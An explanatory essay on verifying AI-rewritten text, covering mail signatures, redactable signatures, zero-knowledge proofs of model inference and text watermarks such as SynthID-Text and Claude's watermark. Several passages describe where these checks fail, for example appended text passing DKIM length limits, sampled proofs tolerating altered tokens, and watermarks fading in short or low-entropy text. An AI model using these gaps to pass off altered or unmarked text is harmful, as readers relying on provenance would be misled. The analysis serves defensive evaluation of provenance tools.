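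Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), sees a reversal of the standard's purpose. People once hoped that signatures would expose fakes, but now that AI pictures look realistic, the practical task is to sign real pictures. His advice to broadcasters includes measuring how many credentials survive their own production process. He notes that specialist news-editing programs don't yet support the standard, so a signed recording can lose its provenance record inside the newsroom that made it.

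Two papers differ on what a missing signature should mean. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that provenance can raise confidence in verified content even if most content stays unverified, and proposes starting with official announcements, election information, evidence and payment authorisations. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that people will keep deleting credentials unless checkers treat a missing one as grounds for suspicion, which would require everyone to sign everything. Only 0.54% of news pictures are signed, so that rule would make nearly all genuine photographs suspect, including those taken by witnesses whose phones can't sign. The first position relies less on signatures and fits the evidence better.

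Very few people attach Content Credentials to written messages, so a missing signature is not evidence of anything. The supplier's mail server already signs the pump email, so anyone who has the original message can verify its wording. The reversal could add a habit of signing commitments. The supplier might tell its regular customers that it signs every delivery commitment as a file, and that they should not book a crew without that file. A message saying "Supplier will deliver 40 pumps by 12 May" would then lack the signed file those customers expect. This works only between firms that have agreed on it, because a first-time customer would have no reason to expect a signature.

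## Tying a rewritten text to its signed source

The customer in the pump dispute has a signed email and an unsigned summary, and nothing ties one to the other. An ordinary signature can't link them, because it stops verifying if any of the wording changes. Other methods can, from keeping a copy of the email to proving mathematically which model wrote the summary.

### What a mail signature covers

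The supplier's mail server signed the polished email with DKIM, the standard set out in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011). The server hashes the message body and puts the result in a new header line, which also names the signing domain and lists the other header lines that the signature covers. The list must include the "From" line. The server then signs these header lines together. The customer's server looks up the domain's public key in the DNS, the internet's directory of names, and checks the signature.

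The signer can be the author's company, a mail provider or a mailing list rather than the author, and it claims only "some responsibility" for the message. So the customer can show that these words passed through a server with the supplier's key, but not which employee wrote them.

Mail systems often make small changes to a message on its way, such as removing spaces. The signing and verifying servers therefore convert the text to a standard form before they hash it, a step called canonicalisation. For the body, the "simple" form ignores only blank lines at the end. The "relaxed" form also ignores spaces at the ends of lines and treats any run of spaces or tabs as a single space.

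| Change to the pump email | Simple | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra blank lines at the end | Passes | Passes |
| Two spaces after "12 May," instead of one | Fails | Passes |
| A line break in a different place | Fails | Fails |
| "probably" in place of "most likely" | Fails | Fails |
| The summary in place of the email | Fails | Fails |

A standard form loose enough to give the email and the summary the same hash would have to ignore "most likely" and the condition about the seals, so a forger could delete both from the email without breaking the signature.

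DKIM lets a signer limit the hash to a set number of bytes at the start of the body. Anyone can then add text after that point without invalidating the signature, so an email with a false summary at the end would still pass the check.

Crocker and colleagues write that archiving "is not a design goal" of DKIM. A domain can replace its keys and withdraw the old ones, so a customer who may need an email in a year should check the signature on arrival and save the public key with the result.

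### Keeping the source beside the rewrite

The simplest way to link a summary to its source email is to keep the whole email, including its headers, and store its hash with the summary. Anyone who has both can check the DKIM signature, confirm that the hash matches and compare the two texts. This takes a few kilobytes of storage per message and also works for translations. A C2PA manifest that lists the email as an ingredient provides a similar link in signed form. The link doesn't help if someone forwards the summary alone, or if the email is confidential or the reader never opens it.

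A planned successor to DKIM would build this into the mail system. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, published their latest working draft on 1 November. Any system that changes a message while forwarding it would have to add a "recipe" for restoring the previous version, and sign the result. Suppose the customer's firm has a mail gateway that puts a summary above each incoming email:

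```
Line 1   Summary: Supplier will deliver 40 pumps by 12 May.
Line 2   We can most likely deliver the 40 pumps by 12 May,
Line 3   provided the seals arrive this week.
```

Recipe   {"b": [{"c": [2, 3]}]}
```

The recipe means "for the body, copy lines 2 to 3". The receiving software follows it, recovers the supplier's exact text and checks that text against the supplier's original signature. The customer could then see which words came from the supplier and which domain added the rest.

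If the gateway replaced the email with the summary, the recipe would have no lines to copy and would have to contain the whole email. The gateway could instead declare that nobody can restore the earlier body. Recipients would then have to decide whether they trust the gateway, for instance because their firm pays for the service. Gondwana (2025), in *A method for describing changes made to an email*, expected such recipes to be used mainly for removing added text and not for "large complex changes", which would include translations and full rewrites.

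A pass under DKIM2 would not mean that the changes were harmless. In their August draft, Clayton and colleagues wrote that the results do not attest to whether modifications "are or are not benign". That draft also let a sender flag a message to ask that later systems not modify it, and included a step for checking that they had complied. The November draft no longer lists that step. DKIM2 also applies only to systems that pass mail on, so it wouldn't cover a summary that the customer's own mail program writes after delivery, as happened with the pumps.

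### Exact quotes and web matches

A model can also return its summary together with the passages it relied on. Ordinary search software then looks for each passage in the signed email, records the position of those it finds, and rejects the rest, including any the model invented. The search takes almost no computing time.

A misleading quote can still pass, such as "Deliver the 40 pumps by 12 May", which appears word for word in the supplier's email. The software could require whole sentences, but here that would mean quoting the entire 87-character email, more than twice the length of the 41-character summary. Quoting makes more sense for a thread of thirty replies, where one full sentence still saves the reader a lot of time. Quoting helps less with translation, because the quote has to stay in the original language, which the reader may not understand.

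When nobody has the source, a reader can search for the same words elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes that platforms let readers highlight a passage and see, with one click, where else on the web it appears. The memo calls this fuzzy provenance because a match is a clue to where a text came from, not proof. A reader who highlights a claim that ginger works far better than chemotherapy might find it only on fact-checking sites and in other social media posts, and then look into it further.

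Search engines can already find exact matches for a text on the web, without cooperation from whoever wrote it. The memo also suggests that AI companies could let search engines index their free chatbots' replies, but concedes that people might work out who had asked the questions, even after the company had removed personal details. Exact matching fails if someone paraphrases the text. It would not help the pump customer, because neither the email nor the summary is on the web.

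### Signatures that survive deletion

A redactable signature lets someone remove parts of a signed text without making the signature invalid. The signer does most of the work in advance:

1. The supplier's software splits the email into pieces, for example single words.
2. It adds a random number to each piece and hashes the two together.
3. It signs the list of hashes.
4. Someone who wants to delete a piece removes the word and its random number but leaves the hash in the list.
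5. The reader's software hashes the remaining pieces, takes the other hashes from the list and checks the signature.

The random numbers stop a reader from recovering a deleted word by hashing every word in a dictionary until one matches. The hashes take up little space. If each is 32 bytes, deleting eight of the email's seventeen words leaves 256 bytes of hashes. C2PA redaction works similarly, but removes statements instead of words.

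Adding or replacing a word invalidates the signature, so "Supplier will deliver 40 pumps by 12 May" would fail the check, because neither "Supplier" nor "will" is in the email. But someone could delete "most likely" and everything after "12 May", leaving "We can deliver the 40 pumps by 12 May". The signature would still be valid, even though the hedge and the condition are gone. The reader's software can show that words are missing, but not what they were. The supplier could prevent this by signing each sentence as a single piece, which would allow whole sentences to be cut from a long report but nothing to be cut from a one-sentence email. This method doesn't work for polishing or translation, because they introduce new words.

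### Proving a stated edit

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For an edited message, the statement would be that there is a text with a valid signature from a particular key, and that a particular edit turns it into the text the reader has. The editor's software needs the signed original, the signature and an exact description of the edit. It checks the signature, carries out the edit, and produces a proof that it did both correctly. The reader can check the proof using the new text, the description of the edit and the signer's public key, without seeing the original.

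This suits edits that follow a fixed rule, such as cropping a photograph, blacking out names or keeping only the third paragraph. It should also take little computation for short texts. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, measured 2.8 microseconds of graphics-chip time to prove one step of BLAKE3, a modern hash function. Each step covers 64 bytes, so the pump email needs two. That figure excludes other parts of the proof, and mail signatures use the older SHA-256, which is harder to prove.

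A proof of this kind is only as informative as the editing rule it covers. With the rule "delete everything after the first comma", the pump email becomes "We can most likely deliver the 40 pumps by 12 May". The proof would be valid even though the condition was missing, but the reader would at least know that something had followed the comma. Polishing has no such rule, because no short description specifies when to change "if" to "provided" and when to leave it alone. The only exact description of what a polishing tool does is the model itself, with its billions of numbers.

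### Proving which model ran

Researchers can now also prove that a particular model produced an output from a particular input. Solberg describes the goal as showing that y = F(W, x, r), where y is the output, F is the model's computation, W is its weights (the numbers it learned in training), x is the input, and r is the random seed that determines which words the model picks. For the pump summary, x would be the email and the mail program's hidden instruction to summarise it. The company first commits to W, in effect by publishing a hash of the weights, so that it can't swap in another model later.

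Running a model consists mostly of adding up long lists of products. A method called sumcheck lets a reader's software verify such a sum without doing all the additions. Suppose a prover has committed to the numbers 2, 5, 3 and 1 and claims that they add up to 11. The formula f(x, y) = 2 + x + 3y − 5xy gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1, and it can also be evaluated at other values of x and y.

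1. The prover adds up the formula for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 7 − 3x.
2. The checker confirms that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 7 and 4, add up to 11. It then picks a random x, say 4, where the line gives −5.
3. The prover sends the formula for x = 4, which is 6 − 17y.
4. The checker confirms that the values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 6 and −11, add up to −5. It picks a random y, say 2, which gives −28.
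5. The checker asks for f(4, 2) from the committed numbers. It is −28, so the claim holds.

A prover who claimed 12 would have to send a false line in the first step, such as 7 − 2x. That line meets the true one only at x = 0, so almost any random x exposes the false claim by the end. Sable draws its random values in this part of the proof from about 2^124 possibilities, so a false claim is very unlikely to pass by chance. Each doubling of the list adds only one round, so a sum of a billion terms takes about thirty rounds.

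Checking is easy, but proving is expensive. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the model's run, and to do so in exact arithmetic that AI chips were not built for. Costs have fallen quickly all the same. In July 2025, *ZKTorch* (2025) took 599 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on hardware where an earlier system needed 3,601. These are some of the reported costs for larger or newer models:

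| System | What it proved | Proving time | Proof size | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | Llama-2-7B, one token | 2,646 s | not given | *DiFR* (2025) |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, one inference | 388 s | 183 kB | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024-token windows | about 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | Solberg |
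| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, one reply | 570 s | 8.4 MB | Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next* |

The hardware, models and security levels differ, and Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly. Sable, for instance, doesn't hide the model's weights, so it suits only models whose weights are public. Even so, it takes about 0.02 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 2,646 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model in the table's first row.

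Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model for Sable, and about 103 times as long for FlashProve-Next. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, a firm that proved 100 summaries of that size a day for one employee would pay $6.40 and store about 14 GB of proofs each day. Song suggests a cheaper arrangement in which the company commits to every reply but proves only a random 1%.

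For a one-line summary, it matters exactly what each system proves. Suppose the model had written "Supplier will deliver 40 pumps by 12 May if the seals arrive" and the mail company cut the line after "May" to fit the screen. According to Solberg, FlashProve, from the AI company Anthropic, would verify the cut reply as a shorter reply, whereas Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should have. FlashProve-Next checks only a sample of the computation, and at its default settings a provider could replace just under half the words of every reply and still pass. Song lists "small tampering with output tokens" among the things the system does not protect against, and changing "can" to "will" would be tampering of that size.

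Sable has a different weakness. Exact proofs need exact arithmetic, so Solberg replaced the original model with a version that uses whole numbers. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the two versions chose the same next token at 86.3% of positions. A mail company would have to serve the whole-number version, or the proof would be about a model that didn't write the summary. FlashProve-Next avoids this by checking the computation the company ran, within a tolerance for rounding.

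Hardware attestation takes much less computation. Some graphics chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of which software they loaded. Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 chip, where this slowed the work by 2.9% with 64 requests at once and by 15.4% with a single request. The reader has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the mail company has to use particular chips. Most firms already trust their chip makers with more than this, so attestation seems the more sensible choice for mail summaries.

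Other checks that take little compute require the checker to have the model. Some store a short fingerprint of the model's internal values, and others run the model again with the same seed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run and 12.44 to check it, but it rests on weaker assumptions than the cryptographic systems do.

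If the supplier of the pumps accused the customer of making up the summary, the customer could use any of these methods to show that model M had produced summary S from email A. But the supplier's actual complaint is that S doesn't mean what A means, and even the strongest proof in the table doesn't address that. The model received "most likely" and "provided the seals arrive this week" and turned them into "will". The proofs would be just as valid for a model trained to drop every condition in its input.

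### Checking the meaning

Software that tests whether two texts agree in meaning has to determine whether someone could accept the source and still deny the rewrite. A typical check splits the summary into claims, finds the relevant source passage for each, and has a model label the claim as supported or not. The pump summary makes about four claims: that the supplier is the one delivering, that there are 40 pumps, that the date is 12 May, and that the delivery is certain. The email supports the first three. A checker that reports the share of supported claims would give the summary a respectable-looking 75%, even though the unsupported claim is the only one in dispute.

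The best evidence on how well such checks work for hedges is the test by Belem and colleagues described earlier. In it, a model judged changes in certainty at least as well as a typical human reader, though readers often disagree about these changes. That is good enough to compare two summarising tools over thousands of messages, but it is a weak basis for a ruling on a single email.

Even a fairly accurate check produces many false alarms when most summaries are sound. If 100 of every 1,000 summaries distort their source, a checker that catches 80% of those but also flags 20% of the good ones would raise 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones, and would miss 20 distorted summaries. These rates are invented, but any checker with a similar error rate will have the same problem.

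Finding omissions requires a check in the opposite direction, from the source to the summary. A simple program could list words such as "if", "provided" and "most likely" in the email and look for their equivalents in the summary. It would have caught the pump error. But it would also flag a summary for leaving out "I'll probably be in the office on Monday", and would miss a condition phrased as "we are waiting on the seals".

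A false alarm does little harm if the mail program responds by showing the source sentence instead of the summary. In the pump example, the customer would have read 87 characters instead of 41.

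## How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that someone with a secret key can detect. Because the pattern is in the words themselves, it survives copying and pasting, and there are no hidden characters for a program to strip out. It can provide evidence that a particular company's model chose the words, but it contains no information about the source text. If a customer pastes an eight-word summary of an email into a chat with the installation crew, the crew would still need the email to check the summary.

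### Tokens and random draws

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary of 50,000 or more. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and the model repeats the process with the new token added to the text.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word might well be "overcast" or "grey" but almost certainly not "sugary". Suppose the model assigns "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. The software picks a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "overcast" if the number is below 0.6 and "grey" otherwise. Over many drafts, about six in ten will use "overcast".

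With a watermark, the software computes the random number from a secret key and the few words just before, so anyone with the key can compute it again later. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves seem random to the players, but someone who has a list of them can check it against pi. The method goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

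### The green-list test

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published an early version that is easy to check by hand. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. It hashes the previous token, together with a secret key if the company wants to keep the test private.
2. It uses the hash to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list's share of the vocabulary is γ.
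3. It adds a fixed bonus to the model's score for every green token before turning the scores into probabilities.
4. It draws the next token.

A bonus of 2, a typical setting, multiplies the odds of a green word against a red one by about 7.4. If "overcast" is green and "grey" is red, the probability of "overcast" goes from 60% to 92%. If both words are on the same list, their relative odds don't change. A stricter version banned red words, which could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". With the bonus, a nearly certain word stays nearly certain even when it is red.

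The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and z is how far G lies above the expected count, in standard deviations. In a 200-token text with γ = 0.25, chance would give 0.25 × 200 = 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. If the text has 80 green tokens, z is 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9. Only about two in a million unwatermarked texts of that length would have 80 or more green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a z threshold of 4, which gives about three false alarms per 100,000 unwatermarked texts.

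The calculation assumes that each token is independent evidence. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack" and a person writes "Barack Obama" thirty times, their text could look machine-written. The detector should therefore count each repeated sequence only once.

At the threshold of 4, the test detected the watermark in 99.4% of 200-token texts from a small model when the bonus was 2, and in 72.9% when it was 1. A bigger bonus makes the watermark easier to detect but changes the model's word choices more.

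### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, designed SynthID-Text to avoid that trade-off. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it chooses each token:

1. The software hashes the secret key with the last four tokens to get a seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a set of scores, each 0 or 1, with one score for each round of a knockout tournament. The usual number of rounds is 30.
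3. The software draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely word enters many times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
5. The winners meet in the next round, which uses the next set of scores. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

A tournament with two rounds needs four candidates. Suppose the model draws "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "overcast", and the seed gives "grey" a 1 in the first round and a 0 in the second, and "overcast" a 0 and then a 1. In the first round, "grey" beats "overcast" in one pair, and "overcast" wins the other because both candidates are the same word. In the second round, "overcast" beats "grey", and the model writes "overcast". Thirty rounds would need about a billion candidates, so the software can instead calculate each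 word's probability of winning.

The average distribution of words does not change because the scores favour each word as often as they count against it. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula for one round. A word with probability p and score g ends the round with probability p(1 + g − r), where r is the total probability of all words that scored 1. For the weather sentence, the four possible sets of scores are equally likely:

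| Score for "overcast" | Score for "grey" | Probability of "overcast" after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 84% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% |

The average of the last column is 60%, exactly where it started. The same holds for every later round.

This is an average over many seeds. With one key and the same four preceding tokens, the scores are the same, so "overcast" gets the same advantage or handicap every time. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that answers to the same question therefore vary somewhat less. Within a single answer, the software makes an ordinary draw whenever the same four tokens come up again, to avoid repeating that advantage or handicap.

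The tournament uses the probabilities of words, not their meanings, so it can affect choices with higher stakes than the ones Anthropic describes, like "overcast" or "grey". If the customer's mail program gave "will" a 70% probability and "may" 30%, the key would help decide which word the customer read. Across many emails, "will" would appear about as often as without a watermark, so the watermark would make summaries neither more overconfident nor more careful on average.

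To detect the watermark, the software recomputes the seed at each position, looks up the 30 scores of the token there, and averages all the scores. Ordinary text averages about 0.5 and watermarked text averages more. Early rounds leave a stronger mark than late ones because each round uses up some of the uncertainty that the next round needs. *TextSeal* (2026) therefore gives the early rounds more weight. In *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026), Chen, Wu and colleagues instead ran every round at 80% strength, and detection of 150-token texts from one small model rose from 68.3% to 74.5%, with one false alarm per 10,000.

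### The Gemini trial and later use

Google tested SynthID-Text with Gemini users. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher and its share of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

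Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are not a sensitive measure, since few people rate an answer because of a near-synonym. Dathathri and colleagues also had people compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions, and found no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities. On a smaller Google model, watermarking with 30 rounds raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%.

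Google DeepMind had announced the method in May 2024 in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). By the time the trial appeared in *Nature* that October, the Gemini chatbots were using the method, and Google released the code for others to use, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported.

Anthropic adopted a version of it in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act, and applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed watermarked models from Claude Fable 5.2 back to Claude Opus 3. Every company has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from Gemini.

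Without the key, outsiders have trouble confirming that a model's text is watermarked. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran a published keyless test on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten set-ups. It never found a watermark, but it did find SynthID-Text in a model on his own computer. A redesigned test found that Fable's word preferences shifted with the preceding text, while those of two Claude models without a watermark did not. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some kinds more than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. After Anthropic added the watermark to the other two models, one of them showed a shift of the same size, which makes the watermark the most likely explanation.

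### Length

The evidence for a watermark, measured by the z-score, grows with the square root of the text's length. If 40% of the tokens are green when chance predicts 25%, z is 2.4 for 50 tokens, 4.9 for 200 and 9.8 for 800.

Recent papers have measured how often detectors find SynthID-Text in texts of different lengths. Besides those from Chen, Wu and colleagues, the main figures come from *TTMark* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of unwatermarked texts it flags by mistake. A stricter limit on this rate makes the detector miss more watermarked texts.

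| Test | Model | False-alarm rate | Shorter text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Wu and colleagues | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 0.1% | 75% at 150 tokens | 94% at 250 |
| Chen, Wu and colleagues | Mistral, 7 billion | 0.1% | 73% at 150 tokens | 92% at 250 |
| Chen, Hu and colleagues | Llama, 3 billion | 0.1% | 72% at 200 tokens | 93% at 400 |
| *Watermarks Without Verification* | two models | 1% | 39% at 200 tokens | 56% to 59% at 400 |

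The detection rate in the last row is much lower, even though that test allowed ten times as many false alarms. The tests used different models and texts, so a detection rate for SynthID-Text is meaningful only alongside a description of how the text was made. Two hundred tokens is roughly 150 English words, which is longer than many business emails.

Watermarks are harder to detect in shorter texts. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a different kind of watermark on two models, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector found 54% and 49% of the watermarked texts at 100 tokens, and 33% and 25% at 50. SynthID-Text might do better or worse at those lengths, but a few dozen words can't provide much evidence of any watermark. Dathathri and colleagues suggest letting the detector return no result when the evidence is weak, which keeps errors low but leaves many short texts unclassified.

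### Freedom of word choice

A watermark can only act where the model has a real choice. The measure of that freedom is entropy, which is high when many words are about equally likely and zero when one word is certain. For SynthID-Text, Chen, Wu and colleagues give the expected score after the first round as ¾ − ¼ × (the sum of the squared probabilities). A score of 0.5 is what ordinary text gets:

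| What the model could write next | Sum of squares | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten words at 10% each | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Two words at 60% and 40% | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Two words at 88% and 12% | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| One certain word | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the last row, every candidate in the tournament is the same word, so it wins whatever its scores are. A choice of 88% to 12% carries some signal, but a detector would need about five of them to get as much evidence as it gets from one choice of 60% to 40%.

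In factual text, there is often only one right choice for the next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right continuation is "Mathematica". In one illustration, Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) marks only eight of a paragraph's 55 words as places where another word would have worked. The failures that Kirchenbauer and colleagues found also involved predictable text. One was a hockey report full of times and scores, and another was a news story that the model had memorised and repeated almost word for word.

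Light proofreading leaves little signal for the same reason, since the person has already chosen nearly all the words.

Code is even harder to watermark, because one wrong symbol can break a program. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) describes code generation as a typical case of low entropy. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, detection of code stayed close to chance at every length, although few of the code samples were long. The watermark can survive in comments and in the variable and function names a model chooses.

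Sampling settings also affect detection. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2, for example, changes a 60–40 split between two words to 88–12. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, discard the least likely words before the draw. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on a model at its recommended settings, which were a temperature of 0.7 and a choice limited to the 20 most likely tokens, or fewer if those were enough to reach 80% of the probability. This left an average of 1.39 tokens to choose from at each step. At a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, the detector found 14% of the watermarked texts, compared with 60.5% at 200 tokens in the team's main test, which used looser settings and a different model and set of texts. The team's own method, which watermarks two tokens at a time, found 36% at the recommended settings.

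Anthropic warns of a similar problem on six of its older models, whose text may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the temperature, top-k or top-p. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which may leave less room for a watermark. The models of stated size in the table of detection rates are small, so those rates may be too high for the models most people use.

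The pump summary is short and factual. If, for simplicity, each of its eight words counts as a token in the green-list test with γ = 0.25, two would be green by chance on average. The model has to take "40", "pumps", "12" and "May" from the email. If it freely chose the other four words, "Supplier", "will", "deliver" and "by", and all four came out green, and one of the fixed words was green by luck, the summary would have five green words and a z of 2.4. About one in 37 eight-word lines written by a person would have at least five green words, and the summary would need seven to pass the threshold of 4. The mail company could pool a hundred such summaries and show that its model had probably written most of them, but it couldn't show that about the line the customer relied on.

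## What a watermark shows about rewritten text

Bergmann (2026) points out in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know* that hardly anyone objected when Google began to watermark Gemini's text in 2024. But in August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark all the text they generate and that users could not switch this off. Within days, according to *Watermarks Without Verification*, thousands of people were arguing about it online and some were cancelling their subscriptions. A program advertised as removing the watermark received more than ten thousand endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub in a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Much of the argument was about rewriting, because people feared that Claude would watermark text they had written themselves and only asked it to correct.

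### Which texts carry the mark, and who can check

Claude adds the watermark while it chooses words, so the mark appears whichever product the text comes from. Anthropic's help page lists the Claude apps, the programming tool Claude Code, the interface other companies use to build Claude into their software, and the versions Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer their cloud customers. If the pump customer's mail program used Claude for its summaries, those summaries would carry the mark even if the customer had never heard of Claude.

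Whether a text has a watermark also depends on when the model produced it. Anthropic first marked models launched from 2 August and added older ones over the autumn. The EU's deadline for the older models was 2 December, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Desyatirikov recorded that the help page still listed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as unmarked on 23 September and listed both as marked by 8 November. By early December all 19 models on the page were marked. A letter that Haiku 4.5 polished in September therefore has no mark, and the same letter polished in December may have one. Anyone who tests an old text and finds no mark needs to know which model might have written it and when.

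Few people can run that test. Anthropic limits its watermark detector to qualifying organisations, such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to some companies that must check their own output. Anyone can use a free tool to check a file for Claude's Content Credentials, but Stellman (2026) reported on 20 November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test text. A university can therefore apply to test a student's essay, but the student can't test it before handing it in.

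Anthropic's help page describes a detected watermark as a "not fully conclusive" signal that Claude may have processed the text. Someone else may have written the original, and someone may have changed the text after Claude processed it. In August, Anthropic wrote that the watermark "cannot distinguish 'Claude wrote this' from 'Claude heavily edited this.'" A negative result is even less conclusive, because the text may be too short for detection or someone may have edited it heavily.

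### A corrected letter and a translated one

The green-list test from the previous section shows how much the kind of rewriting matters. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, not green lists, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose the pump supplier writes a longer letter and a model corrects it, choosing 20 of the 200 tokens in the result. On average, 45 of the supplier's 180 tokens (25%) and 8 of the model's 20 (40%) would be on the green list. The total of 53 is only 3 more than expected by chance, so z is about 0.5. Roughly a third of letters written without a model would score at least as high. Even if all 20 of the model's tokens were green, z would be only 2.4, below the threshold of 4.

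Suppose the supplier writes the letter in Korean and the model translates it into English. The model chooses every English word, even though the supplier decided on every promise and figure.

| What the model did to the 200-token letter | Tokens the model chose | Expected green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Corrected it | 20 | 53 | 0.5 |
| Reworded half of it | 100 | 65 | 2.4 |
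| Translated all of it | 200 | 80 | 4.9 |
| Made it up from a one-line instruction | 200 | 80 | 4.9 |

The last two rows are identical, so a detector can't separate a faithful translation from a letter the model invented. The mark depends on who wrote the words, not on who authored the message. If Claude composes a letter and a human translates it into Korean, the Korean letter has no mark, although its content came from the model.

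A high score doesn't show how much of a text the model wrote. If the model always chooses one token in ten, z still grows with length and reaches 4 at about 13,300 tokens. A 10,000-word report that a person wrote and a model proofread could pass the same threshold as a fully machine-written letter. In practice the report would have to be longer, because a correction rarely leaves the model a choice of words.

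Researchers have tried to find the watermarked passages inside a mixed text instead of scoring the text as a whole. In *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025), every method did worse when the share of human edits rose from 10% to 25%.

### The dispute over Claude's watermark

In *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, Gruber (2026) objects that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" is close to "He jumped at the opportunity", but a careful writer would not treat them as interchangeable. Gruber accepts that a model may write less well in order to be fast or cheap, because he benefits from both, but he rejects any loss of precision for the sake of a hidden signal.

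Anthropic replies that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness, so an unmarked model doesn't always choose the best word either. This answers most of Gruber's complaint. His description of a model that favours words on a green list also fits the older method better than SynthID-Text, which does not change the average probabilities. But Anthropic's promise on its help page that the mark does not change the meaning of a response is too strong, because the key can determine whether the model writes "will" or "may", and that can change the meaning.

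The best independent evidence on quality comes from two open models. *Watermarks Without Verification* compared answers to 500 questions with and without SynthID-Text, and found that the watermark changed the prose no more than rerunning the unwatermarked model with different random numbers did. In programming tests, one model's success rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7% and the other's didn't fall. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this on Claude, because the company has released no matching outputs and has not disclosed its settings. Tests without the watermark key don't settle much, because Desyatirikov found that an open model with no watermark could show a shift in word preferences as large as the one he had measured in Claude.

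Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (The Next Web), points out that Anthropic marks the output of standard editing, such as grammar correction, even though the EU's law exempts it. Edwards (2026), who teaches internet law, answers in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that the law doesn't forbid marks just because it doesn't require them. Anthropic adds that a proofread text may contain too few of Claude's choices for the watermark to be detected, and the arithmetic above supports this for anything as short as an email. Stan's headline is therefore misleading about proofreading, but the objection is sound for heavier help such as translation. If a press office drafts its own release and has Claude translate it, the published translation will carry a detectable mark.

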